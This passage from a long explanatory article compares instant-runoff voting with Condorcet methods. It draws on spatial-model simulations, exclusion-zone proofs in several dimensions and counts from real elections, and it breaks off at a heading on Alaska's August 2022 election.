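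In that four-candidate election, 24% of the voters cast bullet votes, which is below the American rate. Another 24% ranked only the two candidates on the right. In M's contest with L, these ballots hurt her as much as bullet votes do, but the bullet-vote rate does not include them.

This raises a problem with the calibration. McCune and colleagues chose the cut-off to produce a realistic number of bullet votes, but it also determines how many voters rank exactly two candidates. We can calculate both numbers for four random candidates and evenly spread voters, assuming that a voter with nobody in range ranks only the nearest candidate:

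| Candidates ranked | Cut-off of 0.26, evenly spread voters | Rates used for random truncation |
|---|---|---|
| One | 39% | 34% |
| Two | 35% | 20% |
| Three or four | 26% | 46% |

(Ranking three out of four candidates is as good as ranking them all.)

The calculated bullet-vote rate of 39% is close to the 40% that McCune and colleagues report for Michigan, so an even spread probably approximates the larger swing states fairly well. If so, ideological truncation with four candidates leaves only about a quarter of ballots effectively complete, compared with nearly half in the American elections the team used, and the 2.8% gap it produces overstates the effect of truncation. Random truncation, which matches the lengths of real ballots, leaves a gap of 17.8%. That may be too high if partisans are especially likely to omit centrists, so the true figure could well be between 2.8% and 17.8%.

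### Abstention

In the abstention model, everyone who votes ranks all the candidates by true distance, so Black's theorem still applies and a Condorcet method elects the candidate nearest the median of the people who vote. But that median can be far from the median of the whole electorate, because people with no candidate near them stay at home.

Suppose voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the candidates are at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.92. If everyone votes, the candidate at 0.5 gets 60% of the first-place votes and wins under any of the rules. If voters abstain when no candidate is within 0.14 of them, nobody to the left of 0.36 votes. Turnout falls to 64%, and the median of those who vote is at 0.68. The candidate at 0.7 now beats the one at 0.5 by 62.5% to 37.5%, and wins under both IRV and a Condorcet method. Abstention moves the winner outward by 0.2 under both methods, and the gap between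 them is still zero.

This helps explain why abstention raises both averages by about 0.04 without narrowing the gap between them. In some states, abstention widens the gap. In Michigan's bimodal electorate, the gap grows from 0.026 to 0.045 with three candidates and from 0.055 to 0.071 with four.

A likely reason is that abstention limits how many first-place votes the centrist can get under IRV. When everyone votes, she gains first-place votes as her rivals move apart. In the abstention model, she can't get votes from anyone more than 0.14 away, however far out her rivals are. Michigan's median voter is in the valley between the two peaks, where relatively few people are within that distance. IRV can therefore eliminate the centrist and elect one of her opponents even when they are too far out to take many first-place votes from her.

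These results assume that people abstain because no candidate is close enough. McCune and colleagues also tried random abstention but left out the results as uninteresting, as one would expect, since losing voters at random hardly changes the candidates' shares. Many people don't vote for reasons unrelated to the candidates' positions. A cut-off chosen to match total turnout treats all abstention as ideological, so the model probably exaggerates how far winners move outward.

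Political scientists call this kind of abstention alienation, and it has been part of spatial models since work by Hinich and Ordeshook. In *Costly Voting in the Hotelling-Downs Model* (2026), where candidates choose their positions, alienation is the strongest force pushing them apart. McCune and colleagues find that winners become more extreme even though their candidates' positions are drawn at random rather than chosen in response to voters.

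### Misjudged positions

Noise changes more than half the ballots in a four-candidate election but has almost no effect on the average winner under either rule. A voter just to the left of the midpoint between two candidates is as likely to choose the wrong one as a voter the same distance to the right. These mistakes cancel if the electorate is symmetric around the midpoint. Otherwise, the leading candidate usually loses more votes to mistakes than she gains, which shrinks her lead but seldom reverses it.

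Plurality is less robust to misjudged positions, which raise the average distance of its winners from 0.197 to 0.212. The errors cancel out only if they are independent and equally likely in either direction. If a campaign persuaded much of the electorate that a centrist was an extremist, the errors would all go the same way, a case the noise model does not cover.

### Does the gap largely disappear?

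The 5.8% figure is for four candidates and bimodal electorates. The results for all four settings are:

| Setting | Ideal: Condorcet, IRV | Ideal gap | Combined: Condorcet, IRV | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four candidates, bimodal | 0.101, 0.142 | 0.041 (41%) | 0.173, 0.183 | 0.010 (6%) |
| Four candidates, trimodal | 0.086, 0.112 | 0.026 (30%) | 0.133, 0.144 | 0.011 (8%) |
| Three candidates, bimodal | 0.124, 0.144 | 0.020 (16%) | 0.175, 0.192 | 0.017 (10%) |
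| Three candidates, trimodal | 0.110, 0.122 | 0.012 (11%) | 0.146, 0.151 | 0.005 (3%) |

With four candidates, the gap shrinks by more than half in trimodal electorates and by three quarters in bimodal ones. It ends up about the same size in both, so polarisation no longer affects it much.

With three candidates and bimodal electorates, the gap falls only from 0.020 to 0.017, so "largely disappear" is wrong. As a share of the Condorcet winners' distance, the gap drops from 16% to 10%, but most of that drop is again due to the distance growing. If the gap had stayed at 0.020, its share would still have fallen to 11%.

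The averages also conceal big differences between states. These are the gaps for the five that McCune and colleagues report in detail, all with bimodal electorates:

| | Four candidates, ideal | Four candidates, combined | Three candidates, ideal | Three candidates, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 0.035 (36%) | 0.031 (23%) | 0.016 (14%) | 0.014 (9%) |
| California | 0.036 (41%) | 0.004 (3%) | 0.017 (15%) | 0.004 (3%) |
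| Michigan | 0.055 (41%) | 0.019 (8%) | 0.026 (16%) | 0.041 (19%) |
| South Carolina | 0.050 (48%) | 0.012 (6%) | 0.024 (18%) | 0.024 (12%) |
| Vermont | 0.008 (14%) | 0.000 (0%) | 0.004 (5%) | 0.000 (0%) |

In Michigan, with three candidates, the gap grows by more than half. Abstention is responsible, since both kinds of truncation narrow the gap there when applied alone. In South Carolina, the absolute three-candidate gap stays the same, though it changes as a percentage. Alaska keeps most of its gap with four candidates, the number simulated because of the state's top-four elections. But if Alaska's electorate is trimodal, the gap is only 0.007 in the ideal model and 0.001 in the combined one. The shape of Alaska's electorate therefore affects the gap far more than whether the model includes realistic voter behavior.

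The combined model also narrows the gap between IRV and plurality. In three-candidate elections with bimodal electorates, the average plurality winner is 0.036 farther from the median than the average IRV winner under ideal conditions, but only 0.006 farther in the combined model, where IRV is much closer to plurality than to a Condorcet method. With four candidates, IRV's advantage over plurality falls from 0.055 to 0.020. These simulations can be cited against Condorcet methods, but they also weaken the claim that IRV elects more moderate winners than plurality does.

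### When IRV winners are closer to the median

In some states, the combined model reverses the gap. In Michigan's trimodal electorate, the average distances are:

| | Condorcet winner | IRV winner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidates, ideal | 0.109 | 0.120 | 0.011 |
| Three candidates, combined | 0.146 | 0.138 | −0.008 |
| Four candidates, ideal | 0.083 | 0.101 | 0.018 |
| Four candidates, combined | 0.122 | 0.116 | −0.006 |

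The gap can be negative here because the Condorcet winner on these ballots need not be the candidate nearest the median.

The reversals are small, but the two rules elect different people in about 35% of the four-candidate elections in this setting. IRV elects more candidates who are middle of the road or somewhat liberal, and the Condorcet method elects more who are somewhat conservative. IRV also gives candidates on the far right a slightly better chance of winning. These differences almost cancel in the average distance, which ignores direction. So a Michigan voter could have good reason to care which rule the state used, even though neither would elect noticeably more moderate winners overall.

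McCune and colleagues found that, with four candidates and bimodal electorates, ideological truncation eliminates almost the whole gap except where voters are not very spread out, as in Hawaii and the District of Columbia. Random truncation has its largest effect in states evenly balanced between left and right. In Tennessee, which is conservative and has widely spread voters, ideological truncation greatly reduces the gap but random truncation does not. Abstention reduces the percentage gap most in lopsided states and those with little spread, where the gap tends to be small anyway.

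Some of these patterns reverse in trimodal electorates, where random truncation has less effect in balanced states and abstention has less effect in lopsided ones. McCune and colleagues say the cause is unclear. Without an explanation, it would be risky to use a state's average ideology or polarisation to predict whether its gap would survive.

### Bucklin and Borda

McCune and colleagues also tested two other ways of counting ranked ballots, Bucklin voting and the Borda count. Bucklin voting counts first-place votes, then adds second places, then third places, stopping as soon as at least one candidate's total reaches a majority of the ballots. The candidate with the highest total wins. The Borda count gives points by rank. With four candidates, a first place is worth three points, a second place two and a third place one. In these simulations, an unranked candidate gets no points.

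For four candidates and bimodal electorates, the average distances are:

| | Ideal | Ideological truncation | Random truncation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | 0.101 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.173 |
| Bucklin | 0.105 | 0.137 | 0.110 | 0.163 |
| Borda | 0.122 | 0.157 | 0.127 | 0.166 |
| IRV | 0.142 | 0.148 | 0.152 | 0.183 |
| Plurality | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.203 |

In the combined model, a Condorcet method is not the most moderate rule in any state. Counting the District of Columbia as a state, Bucklin has the lowest average distance in 29 states, Borda in 21 and IRV in one, Vermont. With trimodal electorates and four candidates, the average distance is 0.130 under Borda, 0.133 under a Condorcet method and 0.134 under Bucklin.

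Bucklin handles truncated ballots well because it counts a centrist's second places from both sides. In the earlier example, with L at 0.3, M at 0.5 and R at 0.75, if 55% of L's and R's supporters cast bullet votes while M's supporters rank everyone, L beats M head to head by 40% to 39.4%. Only second places from R's supporters help M in that contest. Bucklin also counts her second places from L's supporters, so she wins with 57.4% after two rounds, compared with 52.5% for L and 47.5% for R.

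But L's supporters helped defeat L. If all of them had ranked only L, M's total would have been 39.4% and L would have won. Bucklin therefore gives partisans a reason to leave the centrist off their ballots, and the simulations do not include voters who do this.

The advantage is modest. In the combined model, Bucklin winners are on average 0.010 closer to the median than Condorcet winners, and Condorcet winners are 0.010 closer than IRV winners. If a difference of 0.010 means that the gap between Condorcet and IRV has largely disappeared, the same difference is little reason to prefer Bucklin. Borda's advantage is also less reliable, because under ideological truncation alone its winners are more extreme than IRV's.

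### Would real voters leave the centrist off?

The truncation model assumes that voters don't rank candidates beyond a cut-off distance. McCune and colleagues give an example of where this assumption could be wrong. A voter at −0.5 faces candidates at −0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Only the first is within the cut-off of 0.37, so in the model this voter ranks only that candidate. But someone on the far left may dislike the candidate at 0.4 so much that they rank the one at 0.2 second. Such voters decide whether a centrist wins her head-to-head contests, and it isn't known how many of them there are. McCune and colleagues say they know of no thorough study of why voters cast short ballots.

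Otis and Zawora suggest that supporters of a front-runner may not bother with lower rankings because they expect their first choice to stay in the count. In a center squeeze, the centrist's two rivals lead in first-place votes, so if this is right, their supporters will omit her more often than one would expect from the overall bullet-vote rate. This would have much the same effect as ideological truncation, even though the omissions would not depend on ideological distance.

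Little other work has examined truncation in spatial models. McCune and colleagues cite *Statistical models of ballot truncation in ranked choice elections* (2024), by Hoffman and colleagues, as one of the few attempts to build truncation into a model of voters' preferences. Earlier, Kilgour, Grégoire and A. M. Foley (not the Edward Foley of the state simulations) used simulations to study how IRV's winner changes when the ballot limits the number of candidates people can rank. Dickerson, Martin and McCune studied the same question using real ballots from 1,171 elections in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023).

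Kilgour and colleagues found that limiting ballots to two rankings changed the winner in roughly 20% of simulated elections with four candidates, 30% with five and 40% with six. With real ballots, Dickerson and colleagues found that the same limit changed the winner in only about 10% of elections, and a limit of three changed it in about 3%. Simulated elections seem to be more sensitive to missing rankings than real ones. If that is also true of head-to-head comparisons, ordinary truncation would move Condorcet winners away from the center by less than McCune and colleagues estimate.

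This is only indirect evidence. Dickerson and colleagues shortened the ballots of people who had chosen to rank more candidates, and they studied who wins under IRV, not how the Condorcet winner changes. More than a thousand of the elections were Scottish council contests in which voters chose several councillors at once, so those voters may have filled in their ballots differently.

Both kinds of study use real or simulated IRV ballots to predict how people would vote under another rule. McCune and colleagues acknowledge that voters might rank more candidates under a Condorcet method, in which case the ideal model could be the better one. They doubt that this would happen, because many voters cast short ballots under IRV even though they gain nothing by it, and they add that campaigns might even encourage bullet votes under a Condorcet method. They also accept that other realistic models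 might keep the gap wide, and would like a jurisdiction to adopt a Condorcet method so that its effects can be measured. Atkinson and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

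## Does the result hold when politics has more than one dimension?

A single left–right line has no good place for a voter who wants higher taxes on the rich and much stricter immigration controls. Spatial models can represent such voters by adding one or more dimensions. With two, voters and candidates have positions in a plane. Voters still rank candidates by distance, but Black's theorem no longer applies. If the electorate is roughly symmetric around some centre, a Condorcet method still elects the candidate nearest to it. On a line with evenly spread voters, IRV cannot elect a candidate outside the middle two-thirds if any candidate inside it is running, but this guarantee does not carry over to more dimensions.

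### Three voters without a Condorcet winner

Place three voters at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 3. Candidate P stands on the side between voters 1 and 2, one unit from voter 1. Q stands between voters 2 and 3, one unit from voter 2, and R stands between voters 3 and 1, one unit from voter 3. The distances are:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 2.65 | 2 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.65 |
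| Voter 3 | 2.65 | 2 | 1 |

Q beats P, R beats Q and P beats R, each by two votes to one, so there is no Condorcet winner. *How Many Freemasons Are There?* (2020) points out that this can happen in two dimensions even when every voter prefers nearer candidates.

A fourth candidate at the centre of the triangle would beat all three, but would lose to a candidate at the midpoint of any side. Every position in this plane loses to some other position. Moving a candidate straight towards the line through any two voters brings the candidate closer to both, and two voters are a majority. An unbeatable position would therefore have to be on all three such lines, which have no point in common.

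Plott (1967), in *A Notion of Equilibrium and its Possibility Under Majority Rule*, showed how special an electorate must be for a position to be unbeatable. Suppose an odd number of voters rank candidates by distance, and exactly one voter is at a given position. That position is unbeatable only if the other voters pair off in exactly opposite directions from it, though the two members of a pair needn't be equally far away. For example, with voters at (0, 0), (−1, 0), (3, 0), (0, −2) and (0, 1), nothing beats (0, 0). But if the last voter moves to (0.1, 1), a candidate at (0.05, −0.0025) beats (0, 0) by three votes to two.

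McKelvey (1976) proved in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models* that when no position is unbeatable, a chain of majority votes can lead from any position to any other. In the triangle, reflecting a position in the line through two voters leaves its distance from each of them unchanged, so a proposal just short of the reflection is closer to both and wins their votes. Starting from the centre and reflecting in one side after another, four votes can take the group to positions about 1.7, 3.0, 4.6 and 6.0 units from the centre. Each proposal beats the one before it by two to one, but all three voters prefer the centre to the final position.

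This is alarming for a committee whose chair controls the agenda, but it matters less for an election, where voters rank a few candidates at once and nobody chooses the candidates' positions to keep the chain going. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* simulated three-candidate elections on a line and in a plane, and more than 99% of them had a Condorcet winner.

### What replaces the median voter

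We could take the median on each issue separately, but in a plane the result depends on how we draw the axes. If one side of the triangle is horizontal, the median horizontal and vertical positions give the midpoint of that side. If we rotate the axes so that another side is horizontal, the result moves to the midpoint of that side.

A median line is a better starting point. It has no more than half the voters strictly on either side, and there is one for every direction. If all the median lines pass through a single point, that point is the two-dimensional equivalent of the median voter's position.

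The Condorcet winner is still the candidate nearest the centre when the electorate is symmetric, meaning that for every voter there is another at the same distance on the opposite side of the centre. Any line through the centre then halves the electorate. Suppose candidate $a$ is nearer the centre than candidate $b$. The line that separates their supporters runs midway between the two candidates, at right angles to the line joining them, and the centre is on $a$'s side of it. So $a$'s side contains at least half the voters, and more than half if there are voters between the centre and the dividing line. As in one dimension, the nearer candidate therefore wins every head-to-head contest.

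*Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* has a related proof that covers other ways of measuring distance, such as "city-block" distance, which adds the horizontal and vertical distances together. Let $c$ be the centre of a box of evenly spread voters and $x$ a rival position. Take any voter $y$ who is nearer to $x$ than to $c$, and let $y'$ be the voter's mirror image on the other side of $c$. Then

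$$2d(c,y') = d(y,y') \le d(x,y) + d(x,y') < d(c,y') + d(x,y').$$

So $d(c,y') < d(x,y')$, and the mirror-image voter prefers the centre. Every voter for the rival therefore has a mirror image who votes for the centre, and the voters very close to the centre give it a majority.

Real electorates are never perfectly symmetric, but they don't have to be. Draw the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line, which voting theorists call the yolk, and let its radius be $r$. If $a$ and $b$ are the two candidates' distances from the middle of the circle, with $a < b$, the line dividing their supporters is at least $(b-a)/2$ from the middle, on the farther candidate's side. The parallel median line is at most $r$ from the middle. The nearer candidate therefore wins whenever

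$$b - a > 2r.$$

Black's theorem is the case where $r = 0$. For the three voters in the triangle, $2r$ is 1.73, so distance from the centre determines the winner of few contests. In a large electorate drawn from a symmetric distribution, the circle is tiny, and a Condorcet method can fail to elect the candidate nearest the centre only when another candidate is almost as close.

Two results for IRV on a line also hold in more dimensions, by the same arguments. With three candidates, IRV can fail to elect a Condorcet winner only by eliminating them in the first round, and in a symmetric electorate its winner is no farther from the centre than the plurality winner.

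### Squeezed from more than two sides

A centrist on a line has at most two neighbours, but in a plane more rivals can surround her. Suppose voters are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, and four rivals stand around a candidate at the exact centre, each at distance $D$ towards a different side. The centrist's supporters fill a smaller square with sides of length $D$, so she gets a share $D^2$ of the first-place votes, and the others split the rest equally. IRV eliminates her first if $D^2 < 1/5$, or $D < 0.447$. Since the edge of the square is 0.5 from the centre, she survives the first count only if her rivals are close to the edge. With two rivals on a line of length 1, she would be safe as long as both were more than 1/3 away.

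*Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* uses this squeeze to prove that when voters are spread evenly over a box in two or more dimensions, IRV has no exclusion zone except the whole box. For any smaller region, there is an election in which a candidate from the region runs but a candidate outside it wins.

The proof follows a chain of elections. Any exclusion zone must contain the centre, because the centre would beat any other member of the zone in a two-candidate race. It must also contain everyone who can win an election in which one of its members is running. For the square, the following four elections are enough. (The shares come from the paper's formulas.)

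| Candidates | Eliminated first | A possible winner |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), (0.1, 0.5), (0.9, 0.5), (0.5, 0.1), (0.5, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5), with 16% | (0.5, 0.1) |
| (0.5, 0.1), (0, 0.5), (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.1), with 30% | (0, 0.5) |
| (0, 0.5), (0, 0.18), (0, 0.82) | (0, 0.5), with 32% | (0, 0.82) |
| (0, 0.82), (0, 0), (1, 1) | (0, 0.82), with 31.7% | (1, 1) |

The possible winner of each election is the first to go out in the next. The remaining candidates are always tied, but an exclusion zone has to hold however ties are broken. So the zone must contain (0.5, 0.1), then (0, 0.5), then (0, 0.82), and finally the corner at (1, 1). A corner can lose a two-candidate race to any other position, so the zone must contain every other position too. (The paper prints one of the corners in the last election as (0, 1), but its vote shares are those for (0, 0).)

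In a box with more dimensions, the proof places all the candidates on a flat slice parallel to two of the box's sides. Voters then rank the candidates exactly as if the voters were also on the slice, so a similar chain works there. Repeating this on other slices leads to a corner of the box.

The contrast with Condorcet methods is greater in the square than on a line. With straight-line distance, every disc around the centre, however small, is an exclusion zone for a Condorcet method.

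The theorem connects the centre to a corner through a chain of separate elections, so it doesn't show that a candidate in the corner can win when somebody at the centre is running. It also doesn't show how often IRV elects somebody far out. It implies that a long rectangle has no exclusion zone, however thin and close to a line it is. The proof places two rivals above and below a centrist and very slightly to her left, so that each wins more votes than she does. In a rectangle ten times as long as it is wide, the winner is farther left than the centrist by only 1/800 of the width, and the chain needs about 4,000 such steps to get from the centre to the end. A second issue that hardly matters to voters therefore removes IRV's formal guarantee, but this construction gives little reason to expect winners who are much more extreme.

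Some irregular electorates do have an exclusion zone. The paper's example is a long, thin strip with a large triangle of voters attached near one end and a smaller triangle near the other. With city-block distance, the 61% of voters in the large triangle all prefer any candidate in a region covering most of the shape to any candidate at the far end of the smaller triangle. The last candidate left in that region therefore has a majority and wins.

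This zone protects the larger camp more than it protects moderates, because it includes that camp's extremists. Researchers don't yet know whether any connected shape has a zone when distance is measured in a straight line.

### Voters in a network

The same paper also considers voters who are linked in a network and prefer candidates fewer steps away, as students might if they voted for their closest friend or friend of a friend. In this setting, even checking whether a given group is an exclusion zone is hard. One election in which an outsider beats a member of the group shows that it isn't, but the number of possible sets of candidates doubles with each additional person. The problem is co-NP-complete, so a method that was fast for every network would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

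An approximate method is practical, though. Tomlinson and colleagues applied it to friendship networks from 56 New Jersey middle schools, with 110 to 844 students each. In 33 schools, they found a group that probably works as an exclusion zone in at least 99% of randomly chosen elections that include a candidate from the group. These groups contained 95% of the students on average, so they mostly ruled out a few students on the fringe. In the other 23 schools, the only exclusion zone was the whole school.

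Birmpas, Habibi and colleagues (2026), in *A Tractability Boundary for Exclusion Zones in Instant-Runoff Voting*, found that the exact problem is tractable for planar networks, which can be drawn without any links crossing, but hard for some networks that would be planar if one person were removed. The problem is tractable in a theoretical sense, because their upper bound on the running time for a planar network of $n$ people grows as $n^{77}$. They also count votes differently from Tomlinson and colleagues. When a voter is equally close to two candidates, they give the whole vote to one candidate instead of splitting it, and they use a fixed rule to settle ties between candidates. Even in a network of three people in a row, the middle person alone can be an exclusion zone under their rules but not under those of Tomlinson and colleagues.

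### What the simulations measure

Exclusion zones concern the worst case. Simulations can show what happens in typical elections. Political scientists have run them in several dimensions since the 1970s, but mostly to answer questions other than how far the winner is from the centre.

Chamberlin and Cohen (1978), in *Toward Applicable Social Choice Theory*, used spatial models to compare how often plurality, IRV, the Borda count and the Coombs rule elect the Condorcet winner. This rate is called Condorcet efficiency. Merrill (1984), in *A Comparison of Efficiency of Multicandidate Electoral Systems*, estimated it for seven rules and added a second measure, social-utility efficiency, which is based on how satisfied voters are with the winner on average. Merrill drew voters and candidates from normal distributions and varied the number of candidates, the number of dimensions, how strongly positions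 on different issues were correlated, and how spread out the candidates were compared with the voters. The Borda, Black and Coombs methods did well on both measures and plurality did badly. IRV, which Merrill calls the Hare system, was generally in between. (Black's method is a Condorcet method, so its Condorcet efficiency is 100% by definition.)

It is easy to see why the spread of the candidates matters. If they are much more spread out than the voters, most voters are close together by comparison and rank the same candidate first. That candidate wins under any of these rules. Now suppose instead that three candidates are bunched together in a plane near the centre of a much wider, circular electorate. A voter's first choice then depends almost entirely on the voter's direction, and a candidate at a corner with angle $\theta$ of the triangle they form gets a share

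$$\frac{180^\circ - \theta}{360^\circ}$$

of first-place votes. If the angles are 120°, 30° and 30°, the shares are 16.7%, 41.7% and 41.7%. IRV eliminates the candidate at the widest angle, who is always the one closest to the middle of the three candidates. If she is also closest to the middle of the voters, IRV has eliminated the Condorcet winner.

The moderation gap depends on how often IRV and a Condorcet method choose different winners and on how much farther from the center the IRV winner is when they do. Condorcet efficiency measures only the first. *Election Simulation Survey* (2023) has the same limitation, since it counts how often six rules, including IRV and a Condorcet method, choose the same winner.

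Social-utility efficiency is further from the question. It compares the winner with a candidate picked at random and with the best candidate available:

$$\frac{\text{winner's utility} - \text{average candidate's utility}}{\text{best candidate's utility} - \text{average candidate's utility}},$$

with each term averaged over many elections. To see how this relates to distance from the centre, we can return to three random candidates and evenly spread voters on a line of length 1. Let a candidate's utility be minus the average distance from the voters. For a winner at distance $\delta$ from the centre, that average distance is $1/4 + \delta^2$. The results for the three rules are:

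| Rule | Winner's average distance from the centre | Voters' average distance from the winner | Social-utility efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.170 | 0.293 | 70% |
| IRV | 0.141 | 0.279 | 93% |
| Condorcet method | 0.125 | 0.275 | 100% |

IRV winners are 13% farther from the centre than Condorcet winners, but voters are on average only 1.4% farther from the IRV winner than from the Condorcet winner. Moving a winner slightly away from the centre puts them farther from some voters but closer to others, so the average distance changes little. A study of voter satisfaction can therefore find IRV almost as good as a Condorcet method even when IRV winners are noticeably less moderate.

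This may partly explain why Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) found little difference between most of the 54 rules they tested. They used two spatial models, two sources of survey data and two standard non-spatial models, and measured efficiency by the sum of voters' utilities. Holliday and Pacuit (2024) returned to Merrill's question in *The Social Utility of Voting Revisited*. They also estimate the winner's expected social utility, using spatial models with various numbers of dimensions, so their results don't measure the moderation gap either.

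IRV did worse in *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules* (Zhang, Killewald and colleagues, 2025), which simulated elections with agent-based models. The paper reports a stark gap between Condorcet methods and the other rules, with plurality and IRV last on every metric it used. This does not necessarily conflict with Merrill's "intermediate" ranking of IRV, since a rule's rank depends on which other rules are compared.

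### Adding a dimension to the same electorate

The most direct evidence on the effect of a second dimension comes from *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, by McCune and Wilson. For each of several electorates, they simulated 100,000 three-candidate elections with 4,001 voters, drawing the candidates from the same distribution as the voters. They measured, among other things, how often IRV elects the candidate with the lowest social utility, meaning the greatest total distance from the voters. The table compares one-dimensional electorates with two-dimensional ones that have the same distribution along each axis. The two-peaked electorates have peaks at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5.

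| Distribution on each axis | Line, full rankings | Plane, full rankings | Line, 35% bullet votes | Plane, 35% bullet votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peak | 0.19% | 0.11% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Two equal peaks | 0.69% | 2.70% | 9.8% | 21.2% |
| Two peaks, split 60 to 40 | 3.68% | 3.59% | 3.7% | 3.9% |

Adding a second dimension makes the worst outcome rarer when the electorate has a single peak and more common when it has two equal peaks. If voters are polarised on one issue but have a single peak on the other, the worst outcome occurs 0.42% of the time with full rankings and 2.8% with bullet votes, far less often than when voters are polarised on both. So whether voters are divided on every issue matters more than the number of dimensions.

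As on a line, when IRV elects a weak candidate, the election tends to be a center squeeze. McCune and Wilson also compared the rules in two-dimensional models where voters are polarised on at least one axis. When voters rank every candidate, a Condorcet method elects the lowest-utility candidate slightly less often than IRV, and the difference is substantial only when the electorate is highly polarised. When 35% of voters rank only one candidate, both rules elect the lowest-utility candidate more often, and at about the same rate. Incomplete ballots therefore remove much of the Condorcet advantage in two dimensions as well, at least on this measure, even though these ballots are truncated at random and not because a candidate is too far from the voter.

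## What do ballots from real elections show?

Researchers can recount the ballots from an IRV election to see whether the winner would also have beaten every rival head-to-head. On ballots cast by American voters, IRV and a Condorcet method elect different people about 1% of the time, compared with about 40% in the simulated state elections with four candidates.

These recounts show how often a Condorcet winner exists and how often IRV elects that candidate. The first figure depends only on how people voted, and it matters mainly for judging how often a Condorcet method would need its tie-breaking rule. The second bears on the moderation gap. The two are easy to confuse, partly because both are close to 99% in American elections.

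### How often the two rules agree

Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, collected 182 elections for political office in which nobody had a majority of first-place votes. All but one had a Condorcet winner. IRV elected that candidate in 179 of the remaining 181 and missed in two, the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, and Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022. (Foley and Maskin give 185 elections for the same study, two of them without a Condorcet winner. They seem to be using a version that includes a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California.)

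The failure rate is therefore 2 in 181, or 1.1%. It would be lower if the study had included elections with a first-round majority, since the majority candidate wins those under any of the rules. Graham-Squire and McCune estimate that there are at least 100 such elections, which would bring the rate down to 0.7% or less. But with only two failures, the estimate is imprecise. If the 181 elections were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 4%.

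Results from abroad are similar. Nicholas Stephanopoulos analysed almost 200 foreign IRV elections in *Finding Condorcet* (2024). The abstract on the Election Law Blog reports that IRV "almost always elects the Condorcet winner" and that such a candidate almost always exists. The largest study, by the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy, analysed the roughly 4,000 elections, about half of them political, that supplied the simulations' bullet-vote rates. It found that the two rules agree "an overwhelming amount of the time" and concluded that the choice between them makes little practical difference. The project's data site, *Studying RCV methods with real election data*, lists 567 American, 327 Australian and 1,128 Scottish elections.

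Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted Condorcet winners in similar collections while testing a new voting rule. Their American set runs from 1998 to 2024 and includes 28 elections held by the American Psychological Association. The table puts their counts beside those of two studies that also allow us to work out how often IRV elected the Condorcet winner:

| Elections | Number | With a Condorcet winner | IRV elected the Condorcet winner |
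|---|---|---|---|
| US, no first-round majority (Graham-Squire and McCune) | 182 | 181 (99.5%) | 179 of 181 (98.9%) |
| US (Todd and Volić) | 538 | 536 (99.6%) | – |
| Australia (Todd and Volić) | 328 | 328 (100%) | – |
| Scottish councils (Todd and Volić) | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) | – |
| Mostly Scottish councils (Dickerson and colleagues) | 1,171 | 1,158 (98.9%) | 1,099 of 1,158 (94.9%) |

The last row comes from the study of ballot truncation by Dickerson and colleagues. They found 52 elections in which IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner however many rankings they allowed, and another seven in which it failed with full-length ballots but not with shorter ones. The total of 59 failures, or 5.1%, is well above the American rate, but almost 90% of the elections filled several seats. Parties often run more than one candidate in such contests, and those candidates divide their party's first-place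 votes in a way that is unusual in single-seat elections, so the American figure is a better guide to single-winner elections.

*Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* identifies other misses in the 2021 mayoral election in Hunters Hill, New South Wales, and in a 2021 city council election in Moab, Utah, that filled more than one seat. It interprets both as center squeezes. Its search covered weak winners, not every disagreement between the rules, so there may be more misses.

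### Elections without a Condorcet winner

Both American exceptions were extremely close. In the 2021 election for Minneapolis's Ward 2, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15, according to Todd and Volić. In Oakland, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

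If Arab had won the 15-vote contest, she would have been the Condorcet winner. She would also have won under IRV, because she and Worlobah were the last two in the count. If Hutchinson, the IRV winner, had won the 46-vote contest, he would also have been the Condorcet winner. On the actual ballots, minimax elects the same people as IRV in both cities, so these cycles don't add to the number of American elections in which switching to minimax would have changed the result.

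Cycles are rare in Australian elections, but the sources conflict on whether any occurred. Foley and Maskin say that Stephanopoulos found one mayoral election without a Condorcet winner among 155 contests in New South Wales. Todd and Volić, who got their Australian data from Stephanopoulos, find a Condorcet winner in each of 328 elections.

Small polls are more likely to lack a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 polls from a free online service for ranked voting, and only 74% had a Condorcet winner. Those that did averaged 33 ballots and nine options. With so few voters, an exact tie between two options is quite likely, and a tie can prevent any option from beating all the others. The average American election in their data had about 70,000 voters and five candidates.

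Cycles can also occur among the losing candidates without affecting who wins. McCune and McCune note that two 2021 New York City Council primaries, in districts 27 and 32, had both a Condorcet winner and a cycle among the losers. Voters ranking candidates by distance along a single line could not have produced those cycles.

### Why real elections differ from the simulations

Incomplete ballots can make the rules agree, but they can't be the main reason for the agreement. McCune and colleagues' combined model includes incomplete ballots, and the rules still disagreed in about 35% of its four-candidate elections with Michigan's three-peaked electorate.

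The more likely reason is that many actual elections have only two real contenders. The simulations give all their randomly drawn candidates an equal chance to be known and taken seriously, so a typical simulated election has three or four. When there are only two, the other candidates go out early, and the last round is the same head-to-head contest that a Condorcet method would use to choose between the two contenders. With three candidates, IRV can miss the Condorcet winner only if that candidate has the fewest first-place votes, and a candidate who can beat everyone else head-to-head is seldom in last place.

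### Alaska, August 2022

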